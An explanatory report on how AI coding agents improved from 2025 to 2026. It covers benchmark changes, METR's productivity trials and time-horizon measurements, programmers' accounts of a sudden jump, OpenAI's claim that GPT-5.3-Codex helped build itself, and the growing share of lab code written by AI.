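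No single test has taken its place. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from private company codebases, which models cannot have memorised from the internet, and the best agent in September 2026 resolved 38.8%. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gives looser instructions, more like a colleague's message, and grades the quality of the code as well as whether it works. *SWE-Bench ProMax* tests large-scale reorganisation of existing code. The labs have also turned to their own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal test, Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for the previous model, but published nothing about what the test contains. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) objects that nobody outside the companies can check such numbers.

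These changes of test made progress hard for outsiders to follow. In overlapping months, the same series of models gained about one point a month on Verified and seven a month on Pro. A casual reader of launch announcements might have seen 75%, then 23%, then 80%, and could not have told from those figures how far AI had come. That reader resembles Ball's bystander without a speed gun more than a person growing used to small steps.

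It also made the scores a poor basis for a tripwire. When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified, it wrote that the ability to complete software tasks autonomously was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in its safety framework. Eighteen months later, the company could no longer rely on the test to measure progress.

### The launches of 2025

GitHub previewed an agent mode for Copilot on 6 February 2025. It could edit several files, propose commands for the user to approve, and respond to any resulting errors. On 24 February Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code ran in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and could search and edit a project and run its tests. It needed the user's approval for most actions that could change something, though users could relax this requirement.

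OpenAI followed on 16 May with an agent called Codex, a name it had already used for a model in 2021. The agent ran each task in the cloud on a separate copy of the project, usually for one to thirty minutes, so a user could start several tasks and come back later. OpenAI had trained the underlying model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, partly so that it would keep running tests until they passed.

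None of these was clearly the first. Cursor, a code editor, already had an agent that searched and edited files, ran commands and debugged with little input. Several products, all with AutoGPT as a clumsy predecessor, were released a few months apart, so no single date clearly marks the arrival of agents.

The dates programmers give for the change vary just as much. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 for accepting the AI's changes without reading them, though he recommended it only for throwaway weekend projects. That summer the programmer lmorchard described a month of heavy AI-assisted coding that had clearly sped up the work. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Pawel Jozefiak (2026) dates the change to Claude Code running Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. "Before it I was using AI", he wrote, and afterwards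 he was building an agent that worked while he slept.

Three people who chose to write about it are too few and too self-selected to generalize from. The spread in timing may exist because agents become useful at different times for different work, and because people try them at different times. But Jozefiak's account does not fit the gradualness explanation well. He used these tools constantly and still reported three shocks within twelve months, the second from Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 and the third from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that September. He noticed the changes despite his familiarity with the tools, but they didn't frighten him, and he responded to the third shock by renewing a subscription.

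### METR's trial of experienced developers

Accounts like these are reliable only if programmers can tell how much AI is helping them. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested this between February and June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), it recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

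The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on that job. Because the draw came after the list, developers could not define an easier task once they knew AI was allowed. When it was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and recorded the time each took, including changes after another programmer's review.

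The measure was the percentage change in average completion time,

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

which is negative if AI saves time. Becker and colleagues adjusted it for the forecast difficulty of each task, since the tasks with AI had turned out slightly harder by chance. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI had made these developers slower.

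For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the figures look like this:

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The fourth row is strange because the developers had already done the work, and many had recorded their screens while doing it, yet they still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, so they could tell long jobs from short ones even though they misjudged the tool's effect.

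Screen recordings show part of the reason. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some also found working with AI less effortful, which might well have made the work feel faster, though this is a guess. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether people were trading speed for ease.

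The trial covered only experts working in large, mature codebases with strict standards, where a newcomer, human or machine, lacks much unwritten knowledge. The slowdown was greater on the tasks the developers knew best. Becker and colleagues thought a small new project could easily show a large speedup instead. They also had early evidence that autonomous agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix on some of the same projects, but left out documentation and tests. lmorchard wrote the post in reply to the trial, protesting that its result "directly contradicts my experience". The complaint may be fair, since lmorchard was doing different work, but the developers in the trial also believed that AI had sped them up.

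### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. When METR (2026) published the results in February, it estimated that the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

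METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger. Some developers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people whatever they thought of AI. And some developers now ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long a single task had taken.

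Their reluctance shows that many developers had come to depend on agents and expected a lot from them. This evidence is limited, because the first trial had just shown that developers could expect a lot from a tool that slowed them down.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group studied, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. Looking back to March 2025, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times. The first trial was under way that month, and it found that AI made experienced developers slower. The 1.3 figure is a retrospective estimate rather than a measurement, but the two results can both be true, since the survey covered other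 people and value is not the same as speed.

The developers in the first trial felt a speedup that had not happened, rather than missing a real one because it came in small steps. This may have made the later, real speedup harder to notice. A developer who believed in early 2025 that AI cut a 100-minute job to 80 minutes, and who by the end of the year finished it in 82, would have felt no improvement. By METR's estimates, the second of which is rough, the time had fallen from 119 minutes to 82, almost a third.

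## The winter of 2025–26, when many programmers noticed a jump

In early 2025, the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The following winter, several well-known programmers reported that coding agents had suddenly begun to work, and named the month it happened. Their accounts are the strongest evidence against the first premise of the gradualness explanation, that AI's role grew in small steps. The timing also matters because in February 2026 OpenAI announced a model that it said had helped create itself.

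### The witnesses and their dates

Andrej Karpathy, who had coined the term "vibe coding" a year earlier, wrote in February 2026 that AI had changed programming "not gradually and over time" but "specifically this last December". He thought coding agents basically did not work before that month and basically worked afterwards, because the new models were better, stayed coherent for longer and kept going on large tasks.

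In *November Inflection* (2026), Martin Fowler, a veteran writer on software design, dates the change a month earlier. He quotes Simon Willison, who called it a moment when models get incrementally better "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line" and can suddenly solve much harder problems.

Fowler credits the jump mostly to Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code and partly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which he also places in November. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, but GPT-5.2 followed in December. OpenAI's November model was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 19 November. The corrected date helps reconcile the accounts, because someone who first gave Opus 4.5 serious work a week or two after its release, or who waited for GPT-5.2, would naturally remember the jump as happening in December.

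Staff at OpenAI seem to have felt the change at about the same time. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (5 February 2026), OpenAI wrote that many of its researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months before.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from around August 2025, Ege Erdil said that models were "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks on their own. He said this even though he had reason to talk up the tools, having co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate software engineering completely. GPT-5 was solving three-quarters of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified that same month, so Erdil must have had a stricter standard in mind. Even so, his view differs sharply from Karpathy's only about six months later.

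People at unconnected workplaces reported the same abrupt change within a few weeks of each other, as one would expect if the tools had improved suddenly. But these people read and quote one another, so their reports are not fully independent. Fowler also points to the Christmas break, when people who had been too busy to try the new models finally had time. The holiday could have changed many people's minds at once even if the tools had improved steadily all year, because each person would be comparing December's models with whatever they had last tried. This explanation fits Karpathy and Willison less well, because they used the tools constantly.

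### Programmers who described a slow slide

Others experienced the change as gradual. In January 2026, bigwheels (2026) started a Hacker News discussion of Karpathy's notes on coding with Claude. One programmer, shawabawa3, compared the experience to the fable of the frog that stays in the pot because the water warms slowly. The programmer had gone from copying code from ChatGPT to prompting inside the editor and then to using agents, and wrote, "suddenly I realise I barely hand code anymore".

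Another, Macha, replied that it had been the opposite. Macha said ChatGPT was wrong more than 70% of the time in 2023 and 2024, and the completion tools that followed kept guessing wrong about what Macha was trying to write. By late 2025, agents could do narrow, mechanical jobs, which Macha found useful but "not life changing". In early 2026, Macha could for the first time describe a feature, let an agent write it and send back corrections.

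Macha could also understand why people ignored the claim that the tools now worked, if they were hearing it for the sixth time. This differs from the gradualness explanation, because people may stop reacting to news of progress after earlier news was exaggerated, however large the latest step is.

Some accounts fit both descriptions. Fowler quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill as a witness to the jump, but Tornhill wrote that he produced his last hand-written code some time in late 2025 without realising it at the time. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, insisted that the new models were not incremental improvements, but also wrote that the change had felt less like a light switch than like noticing that rising water had reached his chest. Tornhill, and perhaps Shumer, described a sudden realisation rather than a sudden change.

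The jump also looks smaller in Karpathy's January notes than in his February summary. He wrote that models still made "subtle conceptual errors", acted on wrong assumptions without checking them, and could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised watching them "like a hawk" on any code that mattered. For him, agents had gone from barely usable to very useful under supervision.

### How steady improvement can feel sudden

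A slightly better model can seem like a new kind of tool because of the same arithmetic that explained AutoGPT's failures. The table applies that arithmetic to a task of 100 consecutive steps, where any mistake makes the whole task fail.

| Success on each step | Success on 100 steps | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

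Gains of 1.5 percentage points and then 0.4 on each step take the tool from usually failing to usually working.

Programmers' choice of whether to delegate makes the change sharper still. Suppose a job takes two hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the job anyway. At 98% reliability per step, delegating takes an average of 149 minutes, longer than doing the job by hand. At 99.5%, the average falls to 92 minutes, and at 99.9% to just under an hour. Somewhere between 98% and 99.5%, delegating becomes faster, so a sensible programmer switches to it and may never switch back. Willison's "invisible capability line" could be this break-even point.

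METR's results show that real tasks vary more than this calculation allows. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips had caused all the failures, its chances would have been similar on every task, but whole kinds of work were beyond it. This may be why programmers give different dates for the jump. Those whose daily work became possible for AI in November would notice it that month, while others would notice it in February or not yet at all.

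The tools could have improved smoothly while their usefulness jumped. Gradual progress can explain the lack of alarm only if people experienced it as small steps, and many programmers that winter did not.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure of coding agents over this period is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

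METR first times people on each task. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to work from the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which describes how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

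where t is the time a person needs, k controls how steeply the success rate falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half.

In the original paper, models' horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as their horizons at 50%. If that ratio holds, a model with a five-hour horizon completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Because the curve is symmetric, the model would then have a 20% chance of completing a 25-hour task.

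A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person. An agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The figure doesn't mean that AI can replace five hours of an employee's day, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with automatic checks, and the people it times know as little about the project as a new hire would.

The series below combines several rounds of METR's measurements. The earliest figures come from Wikipedia. Most of the figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-tested 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from VibeCodeHQ's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral*.

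| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 hours |
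| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The later figures are rough. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. It first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then in March corrected a statistical error. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

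METR introduced much longer tasks that November in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The figure for GPT-6 Astra dates from this update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, took that figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the news site The Information.

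### Whether the curve bends in late 2025

If a horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ over a period D, its doubling time is

T = D / log₂(h₂/h₁)

Three Claude models released about a year apart allow a simple test of whether progress sped up. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. The result depends on the horizon of the model between them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimates it at 60 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes, so 90 minutes is also plausible.

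| Horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doubling time, first year | Doubling time, second year |
|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 4.0 months | 2.7 months |
| 60 minutes | 3.1 months | 3.3 months |
| 90 minutes | 2.7 months | 4.0 months |

With METR's central estimate, growth was almost equally fast in both years. With an estimate of 90 minutes, growth slowed down, and with 32 minutes, it sped up. The results for these three models are therefore not good evidence that the growth rate changed.

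Annual figures could hide a jump in a single month, but the releases around November do not show one either. From GPT-5 in August to Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 3.6 hours to 5.3, a doubling time of about six months, which is slower than the trend. The next step, to Opus 4.6, was much faster, with a doubling time of about two months, but it came after the change Karpathy and Willison described. The confidence intervals for all these models are too wide for either step to prove much.

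METR's longer series does speed up, but the change came before that winter. The time horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the labs' computing budgets.

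The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to distrust both comparisons. He re-analysed METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

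In the first year, growth from 4 minutes to an hour took nearly four doublings, but almost three of them fell in the easy stretch. The second year's growth, from one hour to 12, was all beyond it. If Fithian is right, models gained considerably more ability in the second year than in the first, even though the doubling time was about the same. Crossing the easy stretch may also explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. His finding weakens the argument that a straight line on METR's chart means steady progress, though it doesn't place a jump in November.

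Anthropic's composite of many benchmarks turned upwards later, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after following a straight line through Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR later examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

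Critics also say that METR's method could miss a jump or smooth it away. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady trend follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve to a set of tasks with few long ones. Another forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, argues that any software engineer could see how dramatically AI had changed by December 2025, and that METR missed this because it did not test Claude Code or Codex. METR lists both among the programs it can choose to run a model in, so the objection may not apply to every result. The objection is still serious because Fowler credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, and testing the model in other software would capture only part of the combination's effect.

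Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that horizons measured on test tasks are weak evidence about real work. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also found a gap in its November update when it moved away from tasks with automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These findings matter for how close AI is to doing research, but they concern its level of ability more than whether that ability jumped.

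Even people who had followed every point on the fairly smooth curve were surprised. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative because Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, since the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In late February, Coast FM reported in *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) that METR's latest results had turned the mood among those who watched the chart "from feverish to panicked".

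### The model OpenAI called "instrumental in creating itself"

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the same day Anthropic released Opus 4.6. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", and wrote that the team was "blown away" by how much Codex had sped up its own development.

Most of the work behind this statement was the daily upkeep of a large software project. Researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training run and to track patterns throughout. It proposed fixes and built applications that helped researchers compare its behaviour with that of earlier models. Engineers used it to adapt the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, and to find out why stored results were not being reused often enough. During the launch, it helped adjust the number of processors as traffic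 rose and fell.

In one case OpenAI describes, a researcher wanted to know how much more the model got done each time a user gave it an instruction. GPT-5.3-Codex devised simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased and displeased replies, and signs of progress. It then ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report with its conclusions.

People also chose the research behind the release, some of which had taken years. The developer BekahHW wrote in *AI Has Entered the AI Development Loop* that humans "set the goals and approved the changes". The model was not the main development tool, according to a PCMag report that APH Networks reposted as *OpenAI's Newest GPT Model Helped to Build Itself*.

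OpenAI gave no figure for the acceleration, and METR's first trial had shown that such impressions can be far from the truth. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had helped to make itself, barely improved on the main coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, scoring 56.8% against its predecessor's 56.4%. It gained 13 points on a test of work in the terminal and 26 on a test of using a desktop computer.

By February, a company could announce that a model had helped build itself without seeming to break a taboo, because companies had already made similar claims. In May 2025, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improved algorithms, including some used to train the models it ran on. At the launch of GPT-5 that August, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the way it had been made "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", since an earlier model had generated training data for it. Werth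 noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that helped build itself* that Anthropic had recently made a similar statement about Claude Cowork, an agent for office work.

OpenAI had warned about this loop in the 2023 version of its safety framework, saying that an AI able to improve itself might gain abilities faster than people could react. The warning in its February announcement was about hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classed as "High" capability in cybersecurity, and the company added safeguards as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a whole attack. It described no comparable precaution for the model's part in its own development.

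Within hours, the press ran headlines that Codex had built itself, and Werth asked in an article whether AI was becoming self-improving. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called those headlines an overstatement, because other software companies were already using AI for similar jobs, such as managing deployments and handling test results. The correction was fair, but it also gave readers a reason not to worry, because they could recognise the model's work as ordinary engineering, and this had little to do with the size of the step.

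Some people did see a threshold. Dean Ball published his essay on self-improvement that month. BekahHW felt that "we crossed a recursive threshold in February and the internet yawned". *It's happening, isn't it* said that AI was now substantially helping to create better AI, and that the future was now more likely than not to be "very crazy". Chris Painter, who works on preparing for AGI, wrote that "we are not prepared", partly because models were getting nearly full marks on tests for dangerous abilities.

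Investors were alarmed that month. According to Shumer, software companies lost $1 trillion in value in one week. But people who sell software shares because AI might replace the products are afraid for those companies' profits, and they don't need to have a view on whether AI can improve itself.

### What Shumer's essay said about self-improvement

*Something Big Is Happening* (Shumer, 2026), the most widely read warning of the winter, came out four days after GPT-5.3-Codex. It compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had not yet grasped what Covid would do. Wikipedia's article on the essay gives a reported total of more than 80 million views, and VibeCodeHQ joked that "your uncle probably texted it to you". More than any other text that winter, it could have let millions of people know that others were worried too.

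The original essay did raise self-improvement. In *AI is improving itself*, the blogger mickmel quotes a passage where Shumer wrote that the labs made AI good at coding first because AI is built from code. He argued that an AI that writes code well can help build a smarter version of itself, which can help build the next. Shumer then quoted OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex.

Fortune printed a shortened version two days after the original appeared. It kept the comparison with Covid, the warning about office jobs, the practical advice, and Shumer's account of AI doing his technical work while he was away from his computer for four hours. It left out the passage on self-improvement and OpenAI's statement, so readers of that version did not learn that AI was helping to build its successors.

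Shumer himself also focused on work. He told CNBC that his "core message" was that people in the workforce should start using AI. In Fortune, he advised people to pay $20 a month for a good model, experiment for an hour a day, save money and be careful about debt. This is sensible for someone who expects to lose a job, but it does nothing about AI that improves itself. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, a newsletter from The Information, read the essay as a call to adopt AI more urgently.

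His critics mostly responded to the same part of the essay. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, accepted that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. According to the newsletter AI with Alec, in *AIWA "The One Thing" #06*, the point about AI building itself was the most interesting part and was not getting the attention it deserved. Yet the newsletter's headline offered the reassurance that "humans move up the stack", meaning that people would take on higher-level work as this happened.

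## AI writes most of a lab's code and works overnight, 2026

When OpenAI announced in February 2026 that a model had helped create itself, it gave no figure for how much faster the work had gone. Companies did publish the share of their new code that they attribute to AI, but these figures are hard to compare because each company counts differently.

### What a share of code counts

GitHub wrote in February 2023 that Copilot was behind 46% of its users' code on average, counting text from the suggestions they accepted. Google's researchers used a similar count in June 2024 and got 50%, dividing the characters that engineers accepted from completions by those characters plus the ones typed by hand. Late that year, Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at only about 25%, according to AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*. The June count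 leaves out code that engineers paste in, which makes AI's part look larger, so the lower figure doesn't mean the share had halved.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives later figures from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for the share of new code that AI generated and engineers approved. OpenAI has been vaguer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that Codex users wrote almost all of the company's new code, which would include any code those users typed by hand.

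Anthropic counts the lines merged into its production code that it can trace to Claude. For September 2026, it instead gave a share of "code contributions" in a securities filing, which Infobae reported on in October.

| Date | Whose code | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | GitHub Copilot users | 46% | Text from accepted suggestions |
| June 2024 | Google | 50% | Characters accepted, out of those accepted or typed |
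| Late 2024 | Google | about 25% | New code |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | low single digits | Merged lines traced to Claude |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code, approved by engineers |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | "almost all" | Code by people who use Codex |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code, approved by engineers |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | over 80% | Merged lines traced to Claude |
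| September 2026 | Anthropic | over 90% | Code contributions |

Anthropic's count probably missed most of the early help, since it would be odd if Copilot's users had been far ahead of Anthropic's engineers two years earlier. An engineer who copied a function out of a chat window probably left no record that Claude had written it. The true starting point may therefore have been higher than the low single digits, and the rise less steep.

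AI's share of code was smaller outside the leading labs. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that, on average, AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes. Claude Code alone accounted for 4.5% of public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

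### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He said it might be writing essentially all code in twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

The press treated this as news about jobs. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, described industry leaders as "sounding the alarm" and said the change they forecast could eliminate thousands of software jobs. A photo caption turned Amodei's "may" into a flat prediction that AI would write all code within a year.

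Six months later the forecast looked wrong. The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* said it was nowhere near coming true across the industry. But in October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly.

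Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined these statements that month. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, drew on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff to estimate that Claude wrote about 50% of the company's merged lines of code. The share was probably closer to 90% if throwaway scripts also counted, but Redwood thought most listeners would not have understood the forecast that way.

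People also disagreed about what it would mean for AI to write 90% of the code. Amodei complained that critics thought he had been wrong because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. Redwood guessed that having AI write that much code would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Redwood also faulted Amodei for letting a false impression stand when he had a commercial reason to make progress look fast.

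By March 2026, the blog Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it. Its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead concluded that AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines of code, perhaps more, and objected mainly that Amodei had oversimplified. For Anthropic's own code, the company's figures suggest that he was right about the direction but that his timing was up to a year too early.

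### When Anthropic passed 10%, 50% and 90%

Anthropic has published too few figures to date any crossing exactly, but they do narrow the possibilities.

The share of merged code passed 10% some time between Claude Code's preview in late February 2025 and October, when Redwood put it at about half. The 50% mark can be dated from the volume of code. If people write no more than they used to, and total output per person rises by a factor M, AI's share is at least

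1 − 1/M

By the last quarter of 2025, each contributor at Anthropic was merging 2.5 times as much code as before. If people were writing no more code themselves than before, AI wrote at least 60% of the total, so its share probably passed half in the autumn. On the same assumption, AI's share would reach 90% when output was ten times the old level. Output was about eight times the old level in the second quarter of 2026 and rising quickly, so AI probably reached 90% around the middle of the year. It could have done so earlier if people had largely stopped writing code themselves.

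| Share passed | Likely window | Some releases in the window | What the public heard at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | February to October 2025 | Claude Code, Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5 | A forecast of 90% |
| 50% | Autumn 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Amodei's claim that 90% was already true |
| 90% | Mid-2026, or earlier | Fable 5 | "More than 80%", then a filing in October |

Anthropic does not seem to have announced any of these crossings when it happened. The 90% claim came at about the time the merged share passed 50%. Anyone who followed the argument over Amodei's forecast heard the 90% figure first and then heard that it was false.

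The share of Anthropic's code written by AI rose from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months, an average of roughly five percentage points a month. Engineers at Anthropic could experience that as a series of steps, but outsiders could not, because the company published the starting figure only in June 2026, together with the figure for May. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. If gradual change explains the lack of alarm, people must have grown used to each step, yet most of the public could not see the steps at Anthropic until they were over.

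Once AI writes most code, the share it writes also stops being informative. A share of 80% can rise only to 100%, while the amount of code can keep multiplying. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Pichai dropped the measure that October, saying it had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality.

### The evidence in Anthropic's June essay

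*When AI builds itself* lists four stages up to 2026 and a final one, dated "20XX?", in which agents build and train models themselves. By this account, AI had not yet reached the self-improvement threshold, so most of the essay's data is about how much of the work leading up to it Claude could already do.

The best-known figure is the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the increase was work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI let them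 produce four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about such estimates.

A second measure avoids opinions. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one. Claude rewrites the program, times it and tries again. Suppose the original takes 52 minutes to run:

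| Who rewrote the program | Speedup | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1× | 52 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | about 3× | 17 minutes |
| A skilled researcher, after four to eight hours | 4× | 13 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 52× | 1 minute |

The size of these speedups depends on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic cautioned that a real training run would not become 52 times faster. But everyone started from the same program, so the comparison between models is fair. In eleven months Claude went from doing worse than a skilled person to doing far better. This is a clear case of what Chen, Wang and Qu call bounded self-improvement in their survey, since people set both the goal and the test.

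In the third piece of evidence, Claude had more freedom. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. A simple version trains the strong model on answers from the weak one and measures how much of the strong model's ability survives. The score is

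G = (P − W) / (S − W)

where P is how well the strong model does after this training, W is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and S is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If W were 60% and S were 80%, a final result of 70% would give G = 0.5.

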